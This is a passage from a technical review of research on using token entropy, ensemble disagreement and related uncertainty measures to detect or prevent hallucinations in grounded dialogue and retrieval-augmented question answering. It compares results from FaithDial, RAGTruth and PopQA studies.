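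Other experiments on FaithDial found beam search more faithful than sampling. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Factuality and Diversity Reconciled Decoding Method for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation*, tested the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 and scored it with the same kind of classifier. It scored 46.2 with beam search, 36.5 with greedy decoding and 29.2 with nucleus sampling, where higher is more faithful. Yang, Si and Lin (2025), in *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models*, found the same order with the same model but lower scores, at 31.3, 28.5 and 23.4.

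Wan and colleagues' results for other models make the pattern stranger.

| Model | Parameters | Beam search | Nucleus sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 117 million | 66.0% | 91.2% |
| GPT2-medium | 345 million | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| OpenLlama-3B | 3 billion | 68.3% | 95.7% |
| T5-base | 220 million | 99.3% | 87.7% |

(Shares of responses on FaithDial that FaithCritic judged faithful.)

Beam search did much worse than sampling for the two GPT2 models and OpenLlama, which treat the source and the response as one continuous text. It did much better for T5, which processes the source in a separate part of the network. The poor results could come from a fault in how the beam search code handled the first kind of model, or from a real weakness of those models, such as a tendency to repeat themselves when the search looks for very probable text. A fault in the code would have to depend on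 the data, though, because GPT2-small was more faithful with beam search (43.2%) than with nucleus sampling (38.3%) on CMU-DoG.

The paper's sample responses all come from nucleus sampling, so they do not help decide between these explanations. Either way, the baseline matters for UABS because the penalty can only choose among the candidates that beam search finds. If most of them are defective for some other reason, even a good measure of uncertainty will not help much.

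### Is there a signal in dialogue?

Xiao and Wang checked that uncertainty was linked to hallucination in captions before they penalized uncertainty. Wan and colleagues did not report the same check for token entropy or epistemic uncertainty in dialogue, so their experiment cannot show whether these signals were useless or were useful but had negligible weight.

For responses that GPT2-small wrote with nucleus sampling, the average token log-probability had a correlation of −0.265 with the classifier's probability of hallucination, so responses made of more probable tokens were less likely to be hallucinated. This correlation is about as strong as the weakest one between epistemic uncertainty and hallucination in captions (0.269), although the two studies measured hallucination differently. Token probabilities therefore carry some information about faithfulness in dialogue.

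In a related task, where a model answers questions from a given text, entropy also gives some indication of whether an answer is correct. *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations* (2025) reports an average normalized entropy of 0.36 for wrong answers and 0.29 for correct ones, with a large overlap between the two groups.

Yang and colleagues' 2024 method uses token entropy on FaithDial, but not as a penalty. At each step, it combines the entropy with the probability of the top token to estimate the model's confidence. It can hide the source when confidence is high, which lets the model write more freely, and it restores the source when confidence is low. The method scored 48.0 for faithfulness, slightly above beam search at 46.2, and produced more varied responses. Because it also favours tokens that draw on the source, the result doesn't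 isolate the value of entropy. But it is a counterexample to the broad claim that token-level control cannot work in dialogue.

### Repeating the test

The original work on UABS tested it on table descriptions from ToTTo as well as image captions, although Wan and colleagues describe that work as limited to captions. In some ways, the ToTTo experiment is a better reason to doubt UABS than the dialogue test. The experiment used a real ensemble and much heavier penalties and still found no statistically clear gain in faithfulness, though it was too small to rule one out.

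No one appears to have published a repeat of the dialogue test with a tuned weight or a larger model. Wan and colleagues trained three larger models but report UABS only for GPT2-small. The nearest later work is on translation, where Daheim and colleagues found that combining several models reduced hallucination, as measured by how closely the translation matched its source in meaning. Their method combines the models' predictions or outputs and does not penalize disagreement, so their result gives little evidence about whether the UABS penalty would work.

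Repeating the test would take little compute, since five copies of GPT2-small have 585 million parameters in total, about a fifth as many as the OpenLlama model that Wan and colleagues had already trained. FaithDial also has 3,417 validation responses that could be used to choose the weight.

The test would not need many responses if the penalty worked as well as it did on captions, where an epistemic weight of 80 cut BUTD's hallucination rate by about a third. A cut of that size would raise the share of faithful responses from 66% to nearly 78%, and about 230 responses per method would give an 80% chance of detecting the increase. People could judge that many by hand, which would avoid the classifier's errors. They would also have to check whether the responses still answered the question, since a penalty this heavy could make replies more faithful by making them shorter or less informative.

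## Why a confident model can still depart from its source

A heavier penalty might have done better in the dialogue test, but UABS can't catch a hallucination that the model generates with little uncertainty, whatever the penalty weight. Models make some errors with high certainty. Training data can lead a model to generate text its source doesn't support, and an unsupported phrase becomes easy to predict once it has begun. Entropy also rises when there are several harmless choices of wording.

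### Entropy counts choices of wording

Suppose a passage gives a lighthouse's height, 60 metres, but not its age. After the prefix "The tower", a model divides its probability equally among "stands", "rises", "measures" and "reaches", all of which lead to the height. After "The lighthouse is very", it gives 0.97 to "old" and 0.01 each to "tall", "high" and "lofty".

| Prefix | Next tokens | Entropy | Chance of a hallucination |
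|---|---|---|---|
| The tower | four supported tokens at 0.25 | 1.39 | 0% |
| The lighthouse is very | one unsupported token at 0.97, three supported at 0.01 | 0.17 | 97% |

The first entropy is 4 × 0.25 × 1.39 = 1.39, and the second is 0.97 × 0.03 + 3 × 0.01 × 4.61 ≈ 0.17. A penalty on total uncertainty is therefore about eight times as large for the safe prefix as for the dangerous one.

If the two prefixes have the same score so far, ordinary beam search already prefers "old" (log-probability −0.03) to any of the four verbs (−1.39 each). At $\lambda = 1$, the penalty widens this gap from 1.36 to 2.57. The four verbs together have all the probability after "The tower", but the search ranks them as separate candidates, so the supported statement ranks lower because there are several good ways to word it.

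How much this matters depends on how freely the model can phrase its output, and it seems to matter little in short answers. In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) had three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer 2,000 factual questions without a source. For each question, they drew ten extra answers and measured how many agreed with the model's main answer. Agreement in exact wording predicted whether the main answer was correct with an average AUROC of 79.1, where 50 is chance. Counting paraphrases as agreement raised this only to 79.3. If differences in wording had hidden much of the signal, counting them should have helped more.

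Dialogue leaves much more room for paraphrase, and Dziri and colleagues built FaithDial to encourage it. They forbade annotators to copy segments of the passage and told them to reword it as much as possible. The edited replies use about as many words from the passage as the originals, but in much shorter copied stretches. Many also ask a follow-up question or acknowledge what the other person said. A model trained on these replies must spread its probability over many faithful wordings, so its entropy should often be high where it is using the passage properly. No one seems to have measured this on FaithDial, but it would fit the result for long image descriptions, where hallucinated tokens had lower entropy than the rest.

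### Learning unsupported talk from people

A dialogue model can also depart from its source because the people who wrote its training data did. Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, checked how often this happened in Wizard of Wikipedia, CMU-DoG and TopicalChat. Two linguists read 200 random training replies from each dataset and sorted them into four groups: fully supported by the source passage, partly or wholly unsupported, generic (such as "Sounds good"), and supported but unhelpful in the conversation. They counted any opinion, feeling, personal experience or fact missing from the passage as a hallucination, even if the fact was true.

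By this standard, more than 60% of the human replies in every dataset were at least partly hallucinated. The linguists agreed closely, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.89 on Wizard of Wikipedia. Four trained crowd workers then labelled 4,000 more replies from that dataset and found a higher rate, 74.4%. Between 51% and 62% of the hallucinations in each dataset were personal disclosures, such as an opinion or an account of the speaker's experience.

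The researchers then trained three models, GPT2, DoHA and CTRL, on each dataset, and the same linguists judged replies to 200 test prompts per dataset. GPT2 reads the passage and the conversation as one text, while DoHA processes them separately. CTRL is GPT2 with added controls that steer it toward impersonal, supported replies.

| Replies with hallucinated content | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
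|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 62.0% | 66.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT2 | 81.2% | 81.5% | 79.0% |
| DoHA | 68.5% | 72.5% | 78.0% |
| CTRL | 36.0% | 67.0% | 65.2% |

GPT2 hallucinated more than the human writers on all three datasets, by 15 to 19 percentage points. With 200 replies in each group, these differences are more than three times their standard errors. DoHA's increase is clear only on TopicalChat, and CTRL showed no increase. CTRL's hallucination rate on Wizard of Wikipedia was low, but 42% of its replies there were supported yet unhelpful, often because they copied large parts of the passage without responding to the other person.

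GPT2's replies were also more likely to have no supported content. In Wizard of Wikipedia, this was true of 66.0% of its replies, compared with 19.7% of the human replies. When someone asked what it thought about cinematography, GPT2 did not use the definition in the passage and instead claimed to have practised photography for over 15 years.

The decoding method, nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.6, may explain part of this increase. As a simplified example, suppose a model has learned to begin 62% of replies with "I", which leads to a personal story, and 38% with "The", which leads to the passage. A threshold of 0.6 keeps only "I", so every reply becomes a personal story. Greedy decoding has the same effect. A model can therefore learn the proportions in its training data accurately and still hallucinate more often than the people who wrote that data.

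Training of this kind can make a model confident when it is unfaithful. At each position, training raises the probability of whatever the human writer put next, whether or not the passage supports it. If nearly everyone asked about a hobby answered with a personal story, an accurate model will give the opening words of such a story a high probability. Low entropy therefore indicates that a reply is typical of the training data, and typical replies in these datasets are hallucinated.

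This link to confidence is an inference, because the audit did not measure the models' entropy. Dziri and colleagues conjecture something closer to the opposite, that a model often gives the correct reply the highest probability and that sampling introduces errors, but they leave this for later work. Later dialogue experiments gave mixed results. Wan and colleagues found that searching for probable text made T5 more faithful than sampling did but made GPT2-small less faithful, though a fault in their beam search could explain the second result.

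FaithDial is a version of Wizard of Wikipedia in which annotators corrected unfaithful replies, so models trained on it should produce far fewer of them. Dziri and colleagues trained GPT2 on each dataset and tested both models on FaithDial. Their classifier flagged 60.1% of replies as unfaithful after training on Wizard of Wikipedia and 5.8% after training on FaithDial. When they trained GPT2 on Wizard of Wikipedia first and FaithDial second, the classifier flagged 7.2%, so later training on corrected replies can largely undo the effect of the earlier data.

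The models in the UABS test were trained on FaithDial, so unsupported talk in the training data is a poor explanation for the lack of a gain on that dataset. It would be a much better explanation for a system trained on ordinary conversations, or for the news summarisers that Maynez and colleagues studied, which were trained on summaries that also went beyond their sources.

Models trained on FaithDial learn to give fallback replies, which admit that the bot doesn't know and then offer a fact from the passage. In a sample of 45 conversations, 48% contained something the passage could not answer, and in these the annotators had turned about a third of the bot's replies into fallback replies. Such an admission is easy to predict once it has begun, so a heavy uncertainty penalty could favour it even where the passage contains the answer. The faithfulness score might then rise while the conversation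 got worse, much as the heaviest penalties on image captions produced a stock sentence about a missing image.

### Errors made with high certainty

Even a model that can give the right answer sometimes gives a wrong one with high certainty. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, searched for such errors using TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two sets of factual questions that the models answered without a source. They first asked each question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling, and kept the questions that the model consistently answered correctly.

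The researchers then put these questions into two other prompts. In one, a child asks for help with a school project. The other describes two students who need to pass a hard test and contains deliberate spelling mistakes. A wrong answer now meant the model had made an error on a question it could answer. The researchers discarded doubtful cases, such as synonyms of the correct answer, which removed 10% to 45% of the apparent errors.

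They measured certainty in three ways:

- the probability of the answer's first token
- the gap between the two most probable first tokens
- semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely the probability spreads over the groups

The threshold for each measure was the value that best separated equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers fell on the certain side. Models trained to follow instructions were more confident in their errors than their base versions. With the child's prompt, about 20% of the errors by the base version of Mistral-7B had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the errors by the instruction-trained version had a probability of at least 0.9. A version of Gemma with 27 billion parameters was at least as certain of its errors as one with 9 billion.

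These percentages are the share of errors that a filter at the chosen threshold would miss. Any imperfect score misses some errors, so the misses alone don't establish a separate kind of error. Better evidence is that the confident errors tend to recur on the same questions under both prompts. Of the TriviaQA questions that Mistral-7B got wrong with a high first-token probability under at least one prompt, 28% were wrong with a high first-token probability under both. For randomly chosen sets of errors of the same size, the overlap was 5%.

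The spelling mistakes and the story about students who only need a pass could have encouraged wrong answers. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman et al., 2025) therefore repeated the test with 56 more natural prompts, which human raters judged neutral. With ten of these prompts, the models wrongly answered 3.7% to 10.6% of the questions they had answered correctly six times out of six, depending on the model and the question set. Even an instruction to be truthful could cause an error, as when Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer about Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox.

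With the natural prompts, 9% to 43% of these errors were made with high certainty. Measured by first-token probability, the share for Mistral-7B was 17.6% on TriviaQA and 39.6% on Natural Questions. Multiplying these shares by the model's error rates of 4.9% and 9.2% gives an estimate of confident errors on about 0.9% of the questions it could otherwise answer correctly in TriviaQA and 3.6% in Natural Questions. These errors are rare among all answers but make up a large share of the remaining errors, and penalizing uncertainty would not remove them.

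The study also tested whether the distinction between knowing and not knowing an answer is meaningful for these models. The researchers used steering, which shifts a model's internal activations in the direction typical of correct answers. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on questions the models had answered correctly before, but only 5% to 7% of the errors on questions they had never answered correctly. The distinction is therefore real, although the boundary depends on how thoroughly the models are tested. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) points out that testing more wordings of a question can show that an apparent gap in knowledge is a recoverable error.

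These tests show that a model can be certain of a wrong answer when a right one is available to it. But the right answer was in the model's weights, whereas in grounded generation it is in the source. The tests therefore don't show how often this happens with a passage in the prompt, which the experiments with retrieved documents measure more directly.

Newer models still make confident errors. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested models that judge whether a text contains hallucinations and give a confidence score for each decision. The model gpt-6-sol gave a confidence of at least 0.9 in 88% of its decisions, and those decisions contained 69% of its errors. These figures imply that it was wrong about 3.3 times as often when its confidence was below 0.9, so the scores were still informative. But anyone who rechecked only the less confident decisions would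 miss more than two thirds of the errors. The parallel with UABS is loose, because these scores measure confidence in a judgement, whereas UABS penalizes token entropy.

### Unsupported phrases that continue predictably

A hallucination usually runs over several tokens, and most of them are easy to predict from the first. After "The lighthouse has stood for over a", a model can confidently predict "century", whatever the source passage contains. Most of the uncertainty comes earlier, where the reply starts to give the lighthouse's age.

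Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, tested this on RAGTruth, a collection of answers, summaries and descriptions of data that language models wrote from supplied material. Annotators had marked the unsupported stretches. Snel and Oh recalculated the next-token distributions for four of the models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and compared hallucinated tokens with the rest. Entropy had an AUROC close to 80 at the first token of an unsupported stretch, but only slightly above 50 at later tokens. The median stretch was six to eight tokens long, so entropy barely distinguished most hallucinated tokens from the rest.

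A sum over the whole text buries this signal. Suppose that entropies follow bell curves of equal width, that they vary independently from token to token, and that only the first token of an unsupported stretch has a higher average. An AUROC of 80 at that token corresponds to a difference of about 1.19 standard deviations. Adding $n$ tokens together leaves the difference unchanged but multiplies the random variation by $\sqrt{n}$:

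$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1.19}{\sqrt{2n}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a stretch of seven tokens, the AUROC of the sum is about 62. For a reply of 21 tokens, the average length in FaithDial, it is about 57.

Even at the one token where the signal is strong, the penalty is the same for every continuation, because they all share the entropy of their prefix. Suppose the entropy after "The lighthouse" is 2.0 because the model could go on to give either the height or the age. "The lighthouse stands 60 metres tall" and "The lighthouse has stood for over a century" are both penalised for that 2.0, and their later tokens are about equally predictable.

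Snel and Oh also found that the signal at the first token varied greatly between responses. This is a concern for UABS because it compares candidates for a single source, so a pattern that appears only across many sources doesn't help it. Their results depend on where annotators marked the start of each stretch, and they did not separate direct contradictions of the source from added material.

Gabriel and Wang's first-token study is consistent with this. They calculated the entropy of the 100 most probable tokens at the first meaningful position of an answer, skipping openings such as "Answer:". This entropy predicted whether the answer was correct with an average AUROC of 82.0, compared with 79.3 for agreement in meaning among ten extra samples. The advantage was statistically significant in only three of the six combinations of model and question set, so they describe the two methods as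 matching. The entropy method needed about one eleventh as much generation. Adding the agreement score raised the AUROC by only about two points, which suggests that most of the uncertainty about a short answer is already visible at its first meaningful token.

The study did not compare the first token with later ones in the same answer, so it supports the idea of a predictable continuation only indirectly. It covers short English answers that small models gave without a source, and another language model judged whether they were correct. Gabriel and Wang do not expect the measure to catch confident falsehoods, and they caution that it may not transfer to long texts or to answers based on retrieved documents. A long reply has many places where a new claim begins, and a program would first have to find them.

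One remedy is to look at the highest token entropy in a text as well as the average. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) collect the token entropies of answers known to be correct. They then find where a new answer's average and maximum entropy fall within that collection, and combine the two positions into one score. In tests with ten models and eight sets of questions, some of them based on passages, the score did better than other methods that need only one answer and its token probabilities, and was statistically indistinguishable from methods that sample several answers. They also found that correct and hallucinated answers differed in the shape of their entropy distributions after they removed the difference in averages.

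These results suggest that token-level uncertainty can be useful, since a single sharp rise in entropy can be informative even when the sum over tokens is not. But the score detects hallucinations in finished answers, and if UABS used a maximum instead of a sum, every continuation of the uncertain prefix would still get the same penalty.

### What disagreement between models can catch

Epistemic uncertainty, the disagreement within an ensemble, avoids some of these problems. It works best when the uncertainty is about wording. If five models all give a probability of 0.25 to each of the four verbs after "The tower", the epistemic uncertainty is zero and the supported statement receives no penalty.

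The protection fails if the models tend to use different wording. Suppose each of four models gives a probability of 0.97 to a different verb and 0.01 to each of the other three. The average distribution is still flat, with an entropy of 1.39, but each model's entropy is only 0.17, so the epistemic uncertainty is 1.22 even though every verb is faithful. Where the models agree, removing the penalty just leaves the decision to the log-probabilities, which already favoured "old".

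Disagreement between models can't reveal a habit they all learned from the same data. Suppose five models start from different random weights but all train on Wizard of Wikipedia, where people often answer with personal stories. If each model assigns a probability of 0.97 to the start of such a story, the epistemic uncertainty is close to zero. An ensemble of models trained on different datasets could do better. If one model assigns 0.97 to the story and 0.03 to the passage, and another trained on FaithDial does the reverse, the epistemic uncertainty is 0.56, although anyone who has the second model could use it alone.

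There is more hope of catching confident errors on known questions. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues compared the errors of Mistral, Llama and Gemma in pairs, using questions that both models could answer. The overlap between their errors was only 0.09 to 0.16, where 1 means identical sets. If both models make the same number of errors, then when one is wrong, the other is right in about 72% to 83% of cases. Comparing their answers would often expose the error, even if each model was certain.

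It is unclear how much UABS could benefit from this. The three models came from different developers and had different training data, while the members of each ensemble in the caption experiments differed only in their random starting weights, so their errors are probably more alike. Models from different developers also tend to divide text into different tokens, which prevents the averaging UABS needs at each step. The study did not separately report the overlap for highly certain errors.

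Ensembles made by slightly altering one model look even less promising. *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found no clear difference in sensitivity to small input changes between confidently wrong and confidently right answers. If small changes to the model's weights have similar effects, the altered copies will mostly repeat the original's confident errors.

An ensemble also helps little once an unsupported phrase has begun, because UABS gives every model the same prefix. Given "The lighthouse has stood for over a", all five models predict "century", including any that would never have started the sentence that way. The models may disagree strongly where the phrase begins, but UABS measures that disagreement for the prefix, so the supported continuation gets the same penalty as the unsupported one. To use the disagreement, a program would have to let each model write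 its own reply and compare the claims in the finished replies.

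## Uncertainty when a model answers from retrieved documents

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds documents that seem relevant to a question and passes them to a language model, which writes an answer based on them.

Retrieved documents, unlike the passages in FaithDial, may be useless. A search can return a page about the wrong person, or one that lacks the decisive fact, and the model may then answer from what it learned in training. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes how documents reduce uncertainty by supplying missing facts, but add uncertainty if they are irrelevant, incomplete or in conflict. A method like UABS relies on unsupported answers having higher measured uncertainty than supported ones, whatever the search returned.

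### What an added document does to uncertainty

In *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025) compared models' uncertainty when answering with and without a document. They tested the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama2-chat and Mistral on about 3,000 questions each from NQ-open, TriviaQA and PopQA. For each question, they checked the model's most likely answer and sampled ten more to measure its uncertainty.

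All seven of their measures score whole answers. Predictive entropy is the average negative log-probability of the sampled answers $y_1, \dots, y_B$:

$$-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\log p(y_b \mid x).$$

Semantic entropy does the same after grouping the answers by meaning. Two other versions give more weight to the tokens that matter most to the meaning. The other three measures are based only on how much the ten answers differ, not on probabilities. One of these, the degree measure, is the average dissimilarity between pairs of answers.

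The table gives results for PopQA, which has many questions about obscure subjects.

| Model and measure | No document | Random document | Found by keyword search | Relevant document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-chat, predictive entropy | 1.29 | 1.11 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Llama2-chat, semantic entropy | 4.86 | 4.37 | 3.45 | 3.19 |
| Llama2-chat, dissimilarity | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Mistral, predictive entropy | 1.51 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
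| Mistral, semantic entropy | 5.66 | 3.73 | 3.68 | 3.26 |
| Mistral, dissimilarity | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

Even a random document lowered every measure. With one in the prompt, Mistral's ten answers were nearly as uniform as with the relevant document.

Soudani and colleagues conclude that any document lowers uncertainty, which is a little too strong. On TriviaQA, a random document raised predictive entropy from 1.14 to 1.42 for Llama2-chat and from 0.96 to 1.08 for Mistral. Also, only the prompt with a document limited answers to ten tokens. Short answers have less room to vary, so the limit may explain part of the drop in cases where a random document did lower uncertainty. It can't explain the further drop from a random document to a relevant one, because both used the same prompt.

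The drop in average predictive entropy on PopQA must also come from questions where the answer changed, because entropy rose slightly, from 0.90 to 0.91, where Llama2-chat gave the same answer despite the random document. The model may often have replied that the document did not contain the answer. Such replies are all alike, so their entropy would be very low.

Other experiments found less consistent effects. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) tested three newer and larger models on questions they could answer correctly both with and without relevant documents. The documents significantly raised the average token log-probability in seven of twelve combinations of model and question set, but in none of the three combinations that used Natural Questions. In *URAG* (2026), adding ten random documents to ten retrieved ones made most systems less accurate and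 less certain on two of three tasks. Those random documents were mixed with useful ones, whereas in the PopQA test the model received only a random document.

### When the document contradicts the answer

An average over all questions can hide whether uncertainty moves in the right direction for each one. Soudani and colleagues therefore propose five axioms, or conditions, for how uncertainty should change when a trustworthy document is added to the question. Suppose the question asks for the name of Manchester United's stadium and the document says it is Old Trafford. The model's uncertainty should fall if it answers "Old Trafford" both with and without the document, and rise if it answers "Wembley Stadium" both times.

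The table gives average results for Llama2-chat on PopQA under all five conditions. The documents came from a search model, except in the last row, where they were random.

| Effect of adding the document | Uncertainty should | Predictive entropy | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer, and the document supports it | fall | 0.74 → 0.41 | 3.79 → 3.16 |
| Same answer, but the document contradicts it | rise | 0.82 → 0.59 | 4.10 → 3.38 |
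| New answer, which the document supports | fall | 1.42 → 0.30 | 5.09 → 3.01 |
| New answer, which the document contradicts | rise | 1.01 → 0.56 | 4.19 → 3.41 |
| Same answer, and the document is unrelated | stay about the same | 0.90 → 0.91 | 3.90 → 4.32 |

(In the third row the document contradicts the old answer, and in the fourth it supports it.)

Uncertainty fell in both rows where it should have risen. The drops in predictive entropy could be due to chance, but those in semantic entropy were statistically significant. There were exceptions, such as Llama2-chat on TriviaQA, where predictive entropy rose as it should, from 0.89 to 1.36, when a document turned the model's correct answer into a wrong one.

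The label "contradicts" is loose in this table because the researchers applied it to any wrong answer, even though the retrieved document may not mention the subject. They repeated the test for Llama2-chat with an entailment classifier that compared each answer with the document. When the answer stayed the same and the classifier found a contradiction, average uncertainty fell in 57 of 63 combinations of measure, question set and type of document, and none of the six rises was significant.

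These failures also affect semantic entropy and the measures that only compare finished answers, so measuring uncertainty token by token is not the sole cause. A method that groups answers by meaning could avoid every problem with paraphrase and still give its highest confidence score to an answer that its source contradicts.

A measure that fails these conditions can still be useful, because they compare uncertainty before and after adding a document, while a hallucination detector has to compare right and wrong answers that all have documents. In the table, the supported answers still ended with a lower average predictive entropy (0.41 or 0.30) than the contradicted ones (0.59 or 0.56). Across the three question sets, predictive entropy detected Llama2-chat's wrong answers with an AUROC of 62 to 68, and semantic entropy with 64 to 73.

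UABS is in a similar position to the detector. All candidates in a beam share the same documents, so a general fall in uncertainty affects them alike. The penalty helps only if unsupported candidates remain more uncertain than supported ones for the same question, and none of these averages measures that difference.

### Checking the answer against the document

Soudani and colleagues also propose a correction. It multiplies the uncertainty $u$ by a factor that depends mostly on whether the document supports the answer:

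$$u' = (1.20 - 0.05\,a - 0.05\,b - 0.90\,c)\,u.$$

Here $a$ is the agreement between the answers with and without the document, $b$ is the document's support for the old answer, and $c$ is its support for the new one. All three run from 0 to 1. In the best version, $b$ and $c$ come from MiniCheck, a model trained to check claims against a text. Uncertainty falls to 20% of its original value when the answer is unchanged and fully supported, and rises to 120% when the answer changes and the document supports neither version.

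For Llama2-chat, the correction raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 67.5 to 75.9 on NQ-open, from 73.4 to 79.8 on TriviaQA and from 63.8 to 72.5 on PopQA. Mistral's AUROC changed less, rising by 4.0 points on NQ-open and 1.6 on PopQA but falling by 1.2 on TriviaQA.

The gain came mainly from lowering the uncertainty scores of answers that pass MiniCheck, which relies on reading the document, not on the model's uncertainty. The correction can remove 80% from a supported answer's score but add at most 20% to an unsupported one's. When a document contradicted an unchanged answer on NQ-open, semantic entropy rose in 33.8% of cases before the correction and 32.5% after it, so the gain did not come from making uncertainty rise in those cases.

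Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, look at the documents without looking at the answer. They trained a small model to predict how useful each retrieved passage would be to a particular language model, using that model's past right and wrong answers. The score for a question is that of its most useful passage. They tested it with three language models, five passages per question and six question sets, and compared it with perplexity, which is

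$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right).$$

A low perplexity means that the answer consists of tokens the model found probable.

| Language model | AUROC of perplexity | AUROC of semantic entropy | AUROC of passage usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 51–68 | 57–73 | 70–84 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60–83 | 58–79 | 76–86 |
| Mistral-7B | 57–71 | 61–77 | 70–86 |

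(Each range covers the six question sets.)

Passage usefulness had an advantage because its predictor was trained on each language model's earlier mistakes. The gap was widest on questions about things that do not exist, where perplexity scored 51 to 62 and passage usefulness scored 80 to 82. For Gemma2, most measures based on token probabilities also worked noticeably worse at 27 billion parameters than at smaller sizes.

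A system could use this score to warn a user or trigger another search, but UABS couldn't use it to choose an answer, because the passages, and therefore their usefulness, are the same for every candidate in the beam.

### Edited answers and natural errors

Perplexity can look much better than this in a different kind of test. In *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, Ansari and Agrahari (2026) used four models with up to 14 billion parameters and questions from HotpotQA and SQuAD. They collected ordinary answers that the passages supported. To get unsupported answers, they prompted the model to change one small detail, such as a name, date or number, and kept the result only if another language model judged it unsupported. They matched the two groups for length so that a detector could not tell them apart by counting words.

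Perplexity separated the groups with an AUROC between 81 and 91 in all eight combinations of model and question set. It beat the best of three detectors that compare the answer with the source, which scored between 68 and 84. Semantic entropy did worse than perplexity in six of the eight combinations.

The way the errors were made probably explains much of this success. The model wrote the supported answers in response to the question and the edited ones in response to a request for a mistake, but the test scored the edited answers as if they responded to the original question. Replacing the date that the model would have generated with a different one almost guarantees a less probable token. Natural hallucinations aren't made less probable in this way, because the model generates them as it does any other text.

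The result also supports ordinary beam search more than UABS, because perplexity depends only on the log-probabilities, which ordinary beam search already uses to rank candidates. If a passage gives a lighthouse's date as 1890 and a candidate says 1870, the wrong year immediately lowers that candidate's log-probability. The uncertainty penalty at that position is the same for both years.

Ansari and Agrahari then tested natural errors by giving the models only one retrieved passage, which often lacked the answer. In two settings, perplexity fell well below chance:

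| Model and question set | Passages | Unsupported answers out of 100 | AUROC of perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, HotpotQA | 1 | 71 | 28.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B, HotpotQA | 2 | 30 | 75.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B, HotpotQA | 4 | 26 | 82.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, SQuAD | 1 | 93 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, SQuAD | 2 | 43 | 75.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, SQuAD | 4 | 48 | 82.7 |

At an AUROC of 20, an unsupported answer has a lower perplexity than a supported one 80% of the time. Ansari and Agrahari attribute this to a lack of evidence. A good passage makes an unsupported detail improbable because the model gives more probability to the supported one. Without such a passage, the model can complete the answer from memory with high probability, much as models make confident errors when they have no documents.

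They also found a second pattern among the low-perplexity answers that complicates this explanation. Some replies declined to answer but repeated names from the question that were not in the passage, and the judge counted them as unsupported. Many people would call such a reply faithful. If such replies were common, part of the reversal comes from the labels, but there are no counts to show how common they were. The samples are also small. Only seven of Qwen's 100 single-passage answers were supported, and the confidence interval for its AUROC runs from 7 to 40. The tests with two or more passages used separately drawn samples, so the rows are not based on the same questions.

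Still, both reversals are too large to be due to chance, and the recovery with a second passage fits the explanation. The recovery was weaker for a third combination, Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, where perplexity scored only 62 to 66 with two to four passages.

As a final test, Ansari and Agrahari scored 875 of the human-labelled answers in RAGTruth. Perplexity averaged 58.4, far below its result on edited answers. Other models had written these answers, and differences in style between those models and the scoring models may partly explain the low figure.

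*INTRYGUE* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) also found weak results on RAGTruth, using Mistral-7B and two sizes of Llama 2. The highest token entropy in each output had an AUROC of 62 to 67 on answers and 54 to 61 on news summaries, while perplexity had an AUROC of 46 to 64. A maximum should do better than an average here, since Snel and Oh found that entropy in RAGTruth is informative at the first token of an unsupported stretch and almost uninformative after it.

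Kuleshova and colleagues propose a mechanism that could make entropy less reliable when there is text to copy. Induction heads are components that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and continue it the same way, which helps a model repeat facts from a document. Entropy neurons flatten the next-token distribution without favouring any particular token. When the researchers disabled the five strongest induction heads on correct answers, entropy rose, so on balance these heads make the model more certain. But the entropy neurons also became less active, which suggests that copying activates these neurons and they push entropy back up. A correct answer copied from the document can therefore look more uncertain than it would without this effect.

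The experiments support each step but don't show how much of entropy's weakness the mechanism explains. Multiplying entropy by a measure of how inactive the induction heads were raised the AUROC for Llama-2-7B's answers from 65 to 72. This gain is useful, but many errors still go undetected.

### Separating support from truth

When a model adds something from memory, the addition may well be true. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, argue that a detector should catch false claims and let true additions pass. Their method, FRANQ, estimates the probability that a claim is true by treating the supported and unsupported cases separately:

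$$P(\text{true}) = P(\text{faithful})\,P(\text{true} \mid \text{faithful}) + P(\text{unfaithful})\,P(\text{true} \mid \text{unfaithful}).$$

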